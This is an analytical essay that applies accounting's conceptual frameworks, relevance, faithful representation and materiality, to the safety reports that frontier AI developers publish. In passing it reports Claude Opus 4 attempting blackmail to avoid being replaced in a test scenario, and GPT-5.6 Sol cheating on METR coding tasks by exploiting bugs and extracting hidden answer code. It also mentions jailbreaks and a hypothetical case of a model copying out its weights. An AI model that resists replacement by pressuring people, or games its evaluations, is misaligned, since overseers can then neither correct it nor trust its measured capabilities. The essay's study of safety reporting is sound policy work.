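# Qualitative characteristics for AI safety reports, on the model of accounting's conceptual frameworks

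## What accounting's conceptual frameworks are and what AI safety reports contain

In accounting, a conceptual framework is a document that states what financial reports are for and which qualities make the information in them useful. Rules for particular transactions are in separate standards, and the people who write those standards work from the framework. The two most important standard-setting boards are the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes standards for the United States, and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the IFRS standards for more than one hundred other jurisdictions. Both boards' frameworks list a few such qualities, which accountants call qualitative characteristics. The main two are relevance and faithful representation.

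Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When they release a major model, they normally publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card. It describes what dangerous things the model can do, how it behaved in tests, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. Several laws now require such reports, but developers and readers have no agreed criteria for what a good safety report should contain. Accountants have spent decades on the comparable problem of how an organisation should report on itself to readers who know far less about it.

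### The uses and standing of a conceptual framework

*Overview of the Conceptual Framework* (Knubley, McGeachin and Voilo, 2018), a presentation by three IASB staff members, lists the framework's uses. The board uses it to develop standards, preparers (the people who draw up a company's accounts) use it to develop consistent accounting policies, and anyone interpreting a standard can use it to understand what the standard means.

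Preparers use the framework when a company has to account for something that no standard covers, such as a new kind of contract. A standard called IAS 8, which IAS Plus' *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting 2018* summarises, requires management to use its judgement to develop a policy that gives relevant and reliable information. Management looks first at standards on similar matters. It must then consider the framework's definitions of assets, liabilities, income and expenses, and its concepts for deciding when to record an item and at what amount.

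When a standard applies, it overrides the framework. The IASB may issue a new standard that conflicts with the framework, but according to IAS Plus, it must then point out the conflict and explain it in the basis for conclusions, the published reasoning that accompanies a standard.

FASB's framework, a series of documents called Concepts Statements, has a lower standing than the IFRS framework. FASB's Codification, the single collection of binding American accounting rules, classes the Concepts Statements as non-authoritative, along with accounting textbooks and common industry practice. When no rule covers a transaction, an American preparer looks first to binding rules on similar transactions and then to the non-authoritative material, where the Concepts Statements have no fixed priority. An IFRS preparer must consider the framework in that situation. The difference matters less for the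 boards' own work, since both use their frameworks when writing standards.

The lists of characteristics have changed over time. FASB's Concepts Statement 2, from 1980, put relevance and reliability at the top. The IASB's predecessor approved an international Framework in April 1989, and the IASB adopted it in 2001. The two boards then wrote a chapter on qualitative characteristics together and issued it in September 2010. In that chapter faithful representation took the place of reliability, a word that people had understood in too many different ways. (IAS 8 kept the old word.)

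The two boards revised their texts separately in 2018. Knubley and colleagues describe the IASB's earlier version as useful but incomplete, out of date and in places unclear. The IASB added concepts on measurement, disclosure and other subjects, and clarified the roles of prudence (caution in making judgements under uncertainty) and measurement uncertainty. It began using the new text immediately, while preparers had until January 2020. FASB's August 2018 amendments dealt mainly with materiality, which is whether an item matters enough to one company's readers to need reporting. The boards still share the same six characteristics, though the IASB says prudence supports neutrality and FASB leaves prudence out of its definitions. FASB has since added other parts to its framework, ending with a chapter on measurement in 2024.

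### The six characteristics and their two ranks

The definitions below follow FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018), and the IASB's are very close to them.

| Characteristic | Rank | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Fundamental | The information can make a difference to a user's decision. |
| Faithful representation | Fundamental | The report depicts what it claims to depict, completely, neutrally and without error in the description or the process. |
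| Comparability | Enhancing | Users can see real similarities and differences between items. |
| Verifiability | Enhancing | Knowledgeable, independent observers could agree that the depiction is faithful. |
| Timeliness | Enhancing | The information reaches users while it can still influence their decisions. |
| Understandability | Enhancing | The preparer classifies, describes and presents the information clearly and concisely. |

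Information that lacks either fundamental characteristic is useless, however comparable or clear it is. The enhancing characteristics make useful information more useful. They can also be used to choose between two ways of depicting something that are equally relevant and equally faithful.

FASB also describes the order in which to apply the two fundamental characteristics, relevance and faithful representation. The preparer identifies something that users could need to know about, picks the type of information about it that would be most relevant, then checks whether that information is available and can be faithfully represented. If not, the preparer repeats the check with the next most relevant type.

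The procedure can be applied to AI with little change. Suppose readers need to know whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The most relevant information might be the result of a trial in which amateurs attempt the laboratory work with and without the model. A developer that cannot run such a trial, for reasons of time, law or safety, would use the next most relevant type of information, perhaps a trial in which people only write plans. If that were not possible either, it would use a written test of the model's knowledge. Each successive type is easier to obtain but less relevant to the readers' question.

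The cost constraint applies to the whole list and requires that the benefits of reporting something justify the costs. Readers bear costs too, since they must interpret the information they get and look elsewhere for what a report leaves out. FASB weighs costs and benefits for financial reporting in general rather than for each company, but it accepts that differences between companies, such as size, can justify different requirements.

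### The parts of a safety report

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is old for this field, but it is a convenient example because it contains all the main parts of a safety report.

Capability tests measure the most a model can do in some dangerous area, usually biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or autonomous work such as AI research. Scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's best performance. A weak effort produces a low score that can be mistaken for evidence of safety. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards off. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored roughly two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

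Behaviour tests examine what a model tends to do, rather than what it could do if pushed. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and let it read emails implying that another model would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version, the model attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure is not an estimate of how often blackmail would occur in ordinary use, though a reader who saw only the percentage could easily think it was.

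The part on safeguards covers the protections around the model and how well they worked. The protections include training the model to refuse harmful requests, separate programs that monitor conversations and block some of them, and security measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

Outside testing is testing by people the developer does not employ. The American and British government AI institutes tested Claude Opus 4 before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, tested an early version and advised against releasing it. Anthropic published that advice, along with its view that later training had largely fixed the problem.

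The last part is the risk judgement, in which the developer draws a conclusion from everything before it. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed its threshold for dangerous help with weapons, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it released the model under stricter protections. Unlike a test score, which describes something that happened, the judgement concerns what people might do with the model later. Financial accounts also contain both kinds of information, and FASB acknowledges that preparers may have to apply the characteristics differently to forward-looking information than to information about what a company already owns and owes.

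The threshold in that judgement came from a separate document, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Such policies are called safety frameworks, and they set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A safety framework covers all of a developer's models until the developer revises it, whereas a safety report covers one model or a few released together. In accounting, a safety framework is closer to the set of policies that a single company adopts for its own books than to a conceptual framework, with which it has little in common despite the similar name.

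### The laws that require reports

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington research institute of nine laws, bills, codes and proposals up to June 2026, finds the same core in all of them. Developers must have a safety framework, publish it (often in redacted form), assess the risks of their models and take measures to reduce those risks. Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the American rules, supplies the dates for the state laws. The main instruments are these:

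- California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and issue a report with each new frontier model.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and allows 72 hours for reporting an incident.
- Illinois SB 315 adds compulsory annual audits by independent auditors, beginning in 2028.
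- The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which developers may sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, commits signatories to sending regulators a report on each model that poses systemic risk, and it covers a wider range of harms than the American laws do.

Outside evaluation has been the contested item. According to CSIS, in July 2025 California's legislators added a duty to retain an outside evaluator, then removed it from the final text. Under both SB 53 and RAISE, developers need only disclose whether they used one. More countries may pass their own laws. The Australian government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate a duty to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, though Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has released no draft legislation or start date.

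These instruments all require developers to take certain actions and produce certain documents. Some of the laws also address the quality of the information, for instance by prohibiting false statements. But there appears to be no foundational document for safety reports that identifies their readers, defines what makes information useful to them and ranks those qualities for cases where they conflict.

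### The planned standards body

An organisation that might write such a text is in preparation. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms, and had first wanted federal oversight. Stan's outlet, The Next Web, had not independently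 verified the report.

李 (2026) gives the fullest description of the planned work in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an account of the same report for a Chinese financial news site. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, which a centre in the US Commerce Department already does. The group did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments. None of this work amounts to writing a conceptual framework, though writing rules on incident reporting would raise many of the questions that a framework answers. As of early December 2026, there was no confirmed launch. Rosario (2026) reported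 in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that the chief scientist was still calling for industry-wide standards in late November, although he had in mind limits on development, not rules for reports.

A separate, voluntary accord has moved faster. Six companies, including the three above, signed it at the White House on 29 September, and it covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* observes that the accord has no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test. In December the companies accepted deadlines to have an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors of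 financial statements check them against standards that a separate board has written, but the accord's auditors are due a month before the companies' own minimum standards.

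## Whom a report serves, and what makes information relevant and material

Both boards' frameworks state the purpose of financial reports and name their readers before listing the qualities of good information. Information is relevant only to somebody's decision, so a board has to settle which readers' decisions a report should serve before it can work out what is relevant. Accountants call these readers the report's primary users.

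### Why accounting chose investors and creditors

AASB's *The objective of general purpose financial reporting*, the Australian edition of the first chapter of the IASB's conceptual framework, states that financial reports should help existing and potential investors, lenders and other creditors decide about providing resources to a company. These decisions include whether to buy shares, whether to make a loan and how to vote on the directors. To make them, people need to judge how much cash the company will generate, when and with what certainty, and how well its managers have used its resources.

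The IASB gave three reasons for choosing this group. Its members have the most pressing need for the information, and many of them cannot make the company supply it directly. The two boards are responsible to participants in capital markets. The IASB also thought that a report written for investors and creditors would work both in countries where corporate governance centres on shareholders and in those where it also considers other stakeholders.

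Knubley and colleagues list regulators and the general public among the parties whom financial reports do not address, though both may find the reports useful. Managers are also excluded, because they can get the information they want from their own company. A regulator with legal powers is in a similar position, but the IASB's published argument about regulators concerned the stability of the financial system. Some people wanted the boards to consider how new standards would affect stability, and sometimes to put it ahead of investors' needs. The board replied that someone might then argue for delaying reports of changes in asset values, which would deprive investors of information they needed. A safety report that also aimed to keep the public calm, or to protect a national lead in AI, would face the same conflict.

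Some respondents wanted to add employees, customers and regulators to the group of users, while others wanted to limit it to shareholders, since they bear the most risk. The IASB kept the group unchanged in 2018. It had argued earlier that a framework without defined users would become too abstract or vague to apply.

Australia's board did change the group of users for charities, public bodies and other not-for-profit organisations. The users of their reports include donors, taxpayers, people who receive services and members of parliament. Donors decide whether to give, recipients whether to keep relying on the service, and parliaments whether to support a programme. Few of these readers expect a financial return, so they want to know what services the organisation will be able to provide and at what cost. Different information is therefore relevant for a charity than for a bank, even though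 the definition of relevance is the same. Someone writing a framework for safety reports could likewise keep the definition and change the users.

### Stewardship

Stewardship is the careful management of other people's property, and investors use accounts to judge it. In 2010 the two boards left the word out of their shared text but kept a description of the idea. The IASB explained that the word was hard to translate. Some readers still took the omission to mean that managers' accountability had become less important. In 2018 the IASB restored the word and gave it more prominence, accepting that the information needed to judge managers may be partly separate from that needed to forecast cash. It did not make stewardship a separate purpose, because it thought investors judge managers to inform other decisions, such as whether to replace them. FASB made no corresponding change.

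The two uses can call for different information about the same item. Respondents to the IASB disagreed about which measure of an asset was better for judging managers, and the board did not take a side. Some preferred the original cost, because it is easier to verify and closer to what the managers did. Others preferred the current value, which can show how well the managers did compared with the alternatives open to them.

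Safety reports also have both uses. A reader trying to forecast harm wants to know what the new model can do and how strong its protections are, while a reader judging the developer wants to know whether it ran the tests it promised and what it did about bad results. Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 is weak evidence about the version Anthropic released after further training. It is much better evidence for judging Anthropic, because readers can see both the warning and the company's response. To judge a developer, readers also need a fixed promise to compare its conduct with, and they lose it if the developer changes its safety framework without disclosing the change.

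### Who might be the primary users of a safety report

California's legislature partly identified the readers of safety reports in SB 53. In the statute's opening findings, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that mandatory and standardised reporting is necessary to give the government and the public timely and accurate information. It also found that access to information about frontier capabilities would benefit public trust, and that prompt incident reports let the government monitor and respond to risks. The legislature therefore had these two audiences in mind, but it did not rank them, and it did not list outside researchers or businesses that build products on a model as readers.

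The rest of the act divides the information between the two audiences. With each new frontier model, a developer must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. That last item is stewardship information. The state's Office of Emergency Services gets incident reports and, normally every three months, confidential summaries of the risks from the developer's internal use of its models.

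ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, credits the act with allowing the public and independent experts to criticise companies' practices. It also complains that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If that is right, outside readers of the public report are doing part of the regulator's work, and the quality of the report affects how well the law functions.

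*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts, as accountants do, with the purposes of reporting: to raise awareness of risks, push developers towards better safety practices and give governments enough information to regulate well. It then matches types of information to recipients. Only governments would receive details of training runs, computing power and data. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive risk assessments, descriptions of safeguards, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and accounts of incidents and near misses. A developer would receive information from its competitors only if it contributed its own. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, since a technique that makes a model behave well can be both a safeguard and a commercially valuable capability.

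The recipients in this scheme do not include the affected public or businesses that only deploy the models. Kolt and colleagues are designing a secure channel to trusted parties, which avoids giving secrets to competitors or dangerous details to criminals. Financial reports serve a different function, which is to meet the needs that many readers share. The IASB considered whether technology might let each reader assemble a custom report, but kept the single report because it concluded that custom reports would be expensive and would demand more accounting knowledge than many readers have. Separate public and confidential versions of a safety report could combine the two approaches, but the writer of the public version would still need to know who its readers were.

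There are four plausible candidates:

| User | Decisions | Power to demand information |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Whether to regulate, intervene against a developer or prepare defences | Considerable where a law applies, little elsewhere |
| Businesses deploying the model | Whether to buy it, for which tasks, and with what extra protections | Large customers can negotiate; small ones cannot |
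| Outside researchers | What to test next, and whether to dispute the developer's conclusions | None, unless the developer grants access |
| The affected public | Whether to use the product, and which laws and politicians to support | None |

The IASB based its choice of primary users on their pressing need for information and their inability to demand it. On those grounds, the best candidates for a safety report's primary users are the public, outside researchers, small businesses and governments with no legal power over the developer. Governments with such power make more consequential decisions, but they can obtain further information in other ways. Few members of the public will read a long technical report, just as few small shareholders study a company's accounts. Those shareholders rely on analysts who do, and the public could rely on researchers and journalists in the same way. It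 is therefore reasonable to write for a reader with the knowledge of a researcher or journalist, while judging relevance by the public's interests.

### One test result and four readers

Which users a report serves affects how it presents even a single result, such as the roughly two-and-a-half-fold gain in scores in Anthropic's bioweapon-planning trial of Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards off.

For a government preparing for attacks, the relevant result is the one without safeguards, because thieves who stole the model's weights could run the model without them. The government would also want to know which stages of the plans improved, because help with acquiring materials calls for different defences from help with growing a pathogen.

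A hospital or drug company choosing a model will use the version with safeguards on, so the figure has little bearing on its decision. It would learn more from how often the safeguards block legitimate questions about biology, which may seem trivial to the government.

A researcher deciding whether to trust the result needs to know how many people took part, what expertise they had and how the graders scored the plans. Members of the public need to know how much more likely an attack has become now that the model is on sale. To estimate that, they would need to know the trial's result, but also how strong the safeguards are and roughly how many of the people who can write a good plan could carry it out.

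A report that included everything any of the four wanted would be very long, and a developer that could choose its reader afterwards could justify almost any omission. If the public is the primary user, the developer cannot justify leaving out the trial by saying that customers never use the model without its safeguards.

### Predictive and confirmatory value

Once a report's users are identified, information is relevant if it could affect their decisions. In FASB's view, it remains relevant even if some users ignore it or have already learned it elsewhere. The 1989 international framework required that information actually make a difference to decisions. The boards abandoned that test because users draw on many sources and nobody can establish afterwards how much one item affected a decision. The boards can, however, find out whether information is capable of making a difference, mainly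 by asking users when proposing a standard.

Information can make a difference in two ways. One is by having predictive value, which means that users can base their own predictions on it, even if it isn't itself a forecast. Suppose a developer tests three successive models on the same set of simulated computer networks, and they break into 10, 25 and 45 per cent of them. All three figures describe the past, but a reader can use them to estimate how the next model will do. FASB distinguishes predictive value from predictability in the statistical sense, which is how accurately one can predict the next number in a series. An erratic series may still help a reader predict something that matters.

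Information has confirmatory value if it confirms or changes an earlier evaluation. Suppose a developer estimates in its report for one model that its monitoring software will catch 99 per cent of attempts to get help with weapons, then discloses in its next report that an audit of real conversations found a rate of 90 per cent. The share missed was ten times the estimate, so readers can treat the developer's next estimate with more caution. They can also use the audited rate to make predictions about the next model. FASB gives the example of revenue, which investors use both to check last year's forecast and to make next year's.

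Whether a result has predictive value depends on what the reader is predicting. The 84 per cent blackmail rate in Anthropic's artificial scenario is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it can help a reader to predict how a slightly altered version would behave in the same scenario. If a later model scores 5 per cent there, the comparison is some evidence about whether the developer's countermeasures worked. (It would be weaker evidence if the later model had learned to recognise the test.)

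Confirmatory value is harder to achieve, because it requires an earlier judgement definite enough to be wrong. A statement that risk remains acceptable is compatible with almost any later result. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold. That conclusion is slightly better, because later testing could show whether the model had crossed it.

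### Materiality and the individual reporter

Relevance applies to types of information, while materiality applies to a particular item in a particular organisation's report. Under FASB's definition, an omission or misstatement is material if the item is large enough, in the circumstances, that including or correcting it would probably have influenced a reasonable person relying on the report. AASB's *Qualitative characteristics of useful financial information* gives the IASB's definition, under which information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence primary users' decisions.

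The FASB and IASB definitions of materiality were identical in 2010. In 2018 FASB returned to its 1980 wording, which matched how American courts and regulators used the term. It had earlier proposed calling materiality a legal concept, but accountants objected that only lawyers might then be able to judge it. Later in 2018 the IASB added obscuring information to its definition. This would be useful for safety reports, because a developer can publish a worrying result but hide it from most readers by putting it in an appendix among a hundred reassuring ones. The IASB's definition also refers specifically to the decisions of primary users. If a safety report's primary users are researchers and the public, a developer cannot call a finding immaterial just because its customers would not care.

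Neither board sets a numerical threshold for materiality. FASB argues that only people who understand a company's circumstances can judge what is material to it, and that a general rule would replace their judgement with a collective one that is not always better. The circumstances of AI models vary at least as much. A safeguard failure rate of one in a hundred attempts may be immaterial on a model that gets basic biology wrong, but is material on a model with expert knowledge, particularly if hundreds of millions of people can use it. Materiality also depends on the kind of failure. One confirmed case of a model copying its weights to an outside computer would be material even if it happened once in a million runs.

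FASB's argument depends on an experienced and reasonable person who knows the organisation. A developer's staff know the model better than anyone, but they have an interest in releasing it on time. In financial reporting, auditors form their own view of what is material, and investors can sue over a serious misjudgement. Most safety reports have no compulsory audit. A safety board would therefore have a stronger case than FASB for publishing examples of findings that are normally material. FASB included such examples in its 1980 text but left them out in 2018 as unnecessary.

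SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it does not define "material". In AGORA's copy of the act, a risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, and if the harm comes about in one of several listed ways. This definition determines which risks the reports must cover, but not which test results a developer may leave out when it describes those risks.

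Definitions of materiality also differ in the kind of effect that counts. Under financial materiality, an item matters if it could affect the organisation's finances and so its investors' decisions. Under impact materiality, it matters if it reflects a significant effect of the organisation on people or the environment, even if that effect never costs the organisation money. The EU's rules for sustainability reports use both, which is called double materiality. If criminals use a model to defraud ten thousand pensioners of their savings and the developer faces no claims, the fraud is material for its impact but may not be financially material.

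Safety reports need impact materiality because their subject is harm to people outside the company. Financial materiality works especially badly for the largest harms. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so a disaster big enough to bankrupt the developer costs them the same whether it kills a thousand people or a million.

### Rare and severe harm

Much of what a safety report covers will probably never happen. Courts have had to decide when an uncertain event is material, and the leading American case is *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. A company called Basic had denied that it was discussing a merger and later merged, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The company argued that merger talks become material only when the parties agree on price and structure.

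The Court rejected that rule. According to Justia's summary, whether merger talks are material depends on how likely the merger is to go through and how significant it is to the company. The edited opinion in Open Textbooks traces this test to an earlier case, *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*, where an appeals court weighed an event's probability against its expected magnitude in light of the company's activity as a whole. An unlikely event can therefore be material if it is large enough. The Court also held that an insignificant development does not become material because the company denied it.

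Here is an invented example from AI. A developer believes that its model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an event that harms a million people. A new test result persuades its staff that the chance is 3 in 10,000. The expected harm is the probability multiplied by the number of people:

- before the finding, 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 people a year;
- after the finding, 3/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 300 people a year.

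The finding adds 200 people a year to the expected harm. The event is still very unlikely, with a chance of about 0.3 per cent over ten years, so a developer that reported only probable events would leave the finding out. Hardly anyone would defend omitting a flaw that is certain to injure 20 people every year, yet that flaw adds only a tenth as much expected harm. The rare event is therefore more material under the probability and magnitude test.

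In the legal test, a court weighs an event against the whole of the company's activity, so a loss that is material to a small company may be immaterial to a large one. This part of the test should change for safety reports, because two hundred expected victims are just as important when the developer is large. Materiality should still depend on the particular model, its users and its safeguards, but the developer should measure the harm against what matters to the people exposed to it.

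### Whether anyone can estimate such probabilities

The example assumed that the developer knew the figures, and critics can fairly object that nobody does. No record of AI disasters exists from which to calculate a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and an estimate for a new model would rest on a chain of guesses about attackers, safeguards and luck. A developer that wanted to omit the finding could put the new chance at 1.01 in 10,000, which adds only one person to the expected harm, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong. *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, a commentary on the case, observes that the case's formula leaves open how large the product must be before an event is material, and asks how a jury is to decide what the probability was at some time in the distant past.

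The decision to disclose needs much less precision than the example suggests. Suppose the developer has no idea of the starting probability, *p*, but has good evidence that the finding triples it. The finding then raises the expected number of people harmed by 2*p* × 1,000,000, which exceeds the 20 injuries from the certain flaw whenever *p* is greater than 1 in 100,000. The staff need only decide whether *p* is above that level, which is far easier than deciding whether it is 1 or 2 in 10,000. Evidence for the tripling may also be easier to get than evidence for the starting probability, since a developer can run the same trial with and without the model. However, a trial of written plans does not test an actual attack, and a threefold improvement in scores need not mean a threefold increase in risk.

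The developer can also publish the test result and explain why its staff think the risk has changed, without publishing the probability. Readers can then apply their own estimates. Both accounting boards accept very uncertain estimates in some circumstances. Under the IASB's text, as AASB gives it, even a highly uncertain estimate can be useful. FASB warns that an estimate can be too uncertain to be very useful, but adds that it may still be the best information available when nothing more faithful exists.

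American courts have dealt with a related argument in a case about Zicam, a cold remedy whose maker had not disclosed reports that some users lost their sense of smell. The SEC's brief in *Matrixx Initiatives Inc v Siracusano* argued that the shareholders' allegations about the omission were enough to plead materiality under *Basic*. The Supreme Court ruled for the shareholders in 2011 and declined to make statistical significance a condition of materiality. Early and inconclusive evidence of serious harm can therefore be material to investors, and it would be odd to expect less of a safety report.

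Hindsight is a harder problem. People will tend to judge whether an omitted warning was material by whether a disaster followed. When shareholders sue after a disaster, claiming that an earlier statement underplayed the danger, courts tend to look at how far the share price fell when the disaster became public. *Event Driven Suits and the Rethinking of Securities Litigation* (2023) argues that this fall is almost never a reasonable measure of the statement's effect, and that courts should ask whether the misstatement had raised the price by a meaningful amount. Anyone judging a safety report should likewise look at what the developer knew when it published. If the omitted finding had raised the estimated chance of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the omission was serious even if no disaster followed. A developer could make its decision to omit findings easier to review by recording,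 before release, what it left out, its reasons and the rough probabilities it had in mind.

The objection still holds to some extent where the evidence is so thin that experts' estimates differ by factors of a thousand. In the example, if the starting chance were 1 in 10,000,000, the finding would add only 0.2 people a year to the expected harm, and the developer could reasonably leave it out. Experts who put the chance at 1 in 10,000 would disagree, and defining materiality cannot settle which estimate is right. Because the developer has an interest in the lower figure and its readers bear the harm if that figure is wrong, it is safer in such cases to disclose both the finding and the disagreement.

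## Faithful representation and measurement uncertainty

A developer that decides to disclose an uncertain finding still has to represent it faithfully. FASB accepts that a description is rarely perfectly complete, neutral and free from error, but asks for as much of each quality as possible.

A complete description includes everything a reader needs to understand the item. For a group of buildings, that means at least what they are, a figure for all of them, and what the figure represents, such as original cost or current value. Sometimes readers also need to know how the company arrived at the figure.

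A description is neutral if the preparer has not selected, emphasised or played down information to make readers react favourably or unfavourably. Neutral information can still influence people's decisions.

A figure can be "free from error" without being exactly right. The description must contain no mistakes or omissions, and the preparer must have chosen and carried out the process behind the figure without mistakes.

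A description can be faithful without being useful. In FASB's example, a company that received property through a government grant accurately reports that the property cost nothing, but that information probably won't help investors much. Likewise, a developer could accurately report that its model refused a hundred crudely worded requests for bomb recipes without giving readers much useful information.

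### Why the boards dropped "reliability"

Before 2010 both boards called this quality "reliability". FASB's 1980 text listed faithfulness, verifiability and neutrality as aspects of it. The international framework of 1989 described reliable information as free from material error and bias, and as something users could depend on. Some people who commented on FASB's proposed standards took reliability to mean mainly verifiability or the absence of material error, others faithfulness and neutrality, and some apparently precision.

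These readings can lead to different decisions about the same item, such as a company's estimate of what a lawsuit will cost it. Someone who wants precision would leave the estimate out. One who wants verifiability would ask whether another accountant would reach a similar figure, and one who wants faithfulness would accept a rough figure if the company explained it well.

Many respondents opposed replacing "reliability" with "faithful representation" and told the boards to explain "reliability" better. But the meanings they gave for reliability were often closer to verifiability than to what the boards had intended, and FASB took this as confirmation that the word had failed to convey the intended meaning.

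The word "reliable" would cause the same trouble in safety reports. Another set of runs might well reproduce Anthropic's 84 per cent blackmail rate, which would make the figure reliable in one sense, even though it can't be used to estimate how often blackmail would occur in ordinary use.

### Completeness: results with and without safeguards

A safety report can be incomplete even when every result in it is correct. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test two versions of each model: one that refuses nothing, and the one that customers will use. Testing the first estimates what someone could do after stealing the model or getting round its safeguards, while testing the second shows how well those safeguards work.

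Either set of results can mislead on its own. A model that refuses every dangerous request may look harmless although it knows a great deal about weapons, while a model that answers such requests may look alarming although it knows too little to help. Bowen and colleagues set out what follows from each combination:

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
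| **Tests find no dangerous capability** | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe to release, but later models will need better safeguards |
| **Tests find dangerous capability** | May be safe behind controlled access, if the developer protects the weights | Not safe to release until safeguards improve |

Few of the developers' disclosures they reviewed covered both versions. OpenAI's did for its o1 model. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not report how often these still refused, or any results with safeguards on. Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Meta's public account of its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 was a single sentence that left unclear which version it had tested. DeepSeek's model card for V3 included no safety evaluation.

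Bowen and colleagues also compared four commercial models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. They then measured compliance with 39 questions that were more openly dangerous. GPT-4o and o1 were about equally accurate, at 70 to 75 per cent, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous questions and o1 with only 10 to 15 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1, but its accuracy was 45 per cent. A reader would need both the accuracy scores and the compliance rates to distinguish o1 from both GPT-4o and Gemini.

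Bowen and colleagues argue that refusal tests are useful even if a model cannot help with a weapon, because they show whether the safeguards will be adequate for later, more capable models. This is their reply to the objection that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. Their reply is stronger given their other point, that capability tests give only a lower limit on what a model can do, because testers may not have found the best way to use it. A finding of "no dangerous capability" is therefore rarely secure enough to make the safeguards irrelevant. Testing a version without safeguards does carry a risk, since such a version is dangerous to create and store.

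Practice in 2026 has partly caught up. In June, OpenAI gave METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, though METR (2026) did not state which version produced its published figures. In its November system card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI assigns levels of dangerous capability and admits that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards, according to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. To make the comparison that Bowen and colleagues want, a reader would also need to know whether the capability levels came from a version without safeguards.

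Reporting results only before and after safeguards may be too simple for Anthropic's latest release. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A complete report would need results for the model without safeguards and for each product.

### Estimates that are faithful without being accurate

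Companies often have to estimate amounts that nobody can observe, such as the price an unlisted business would fetch. FASB treats such an estimate as faithful if the company clearly describes it as an estimate, chooses a suitable method, applies that method without mistakes, and explains its nature and limits.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is a hard case for this definition. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR used the results to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

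The difficulty was that Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
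|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

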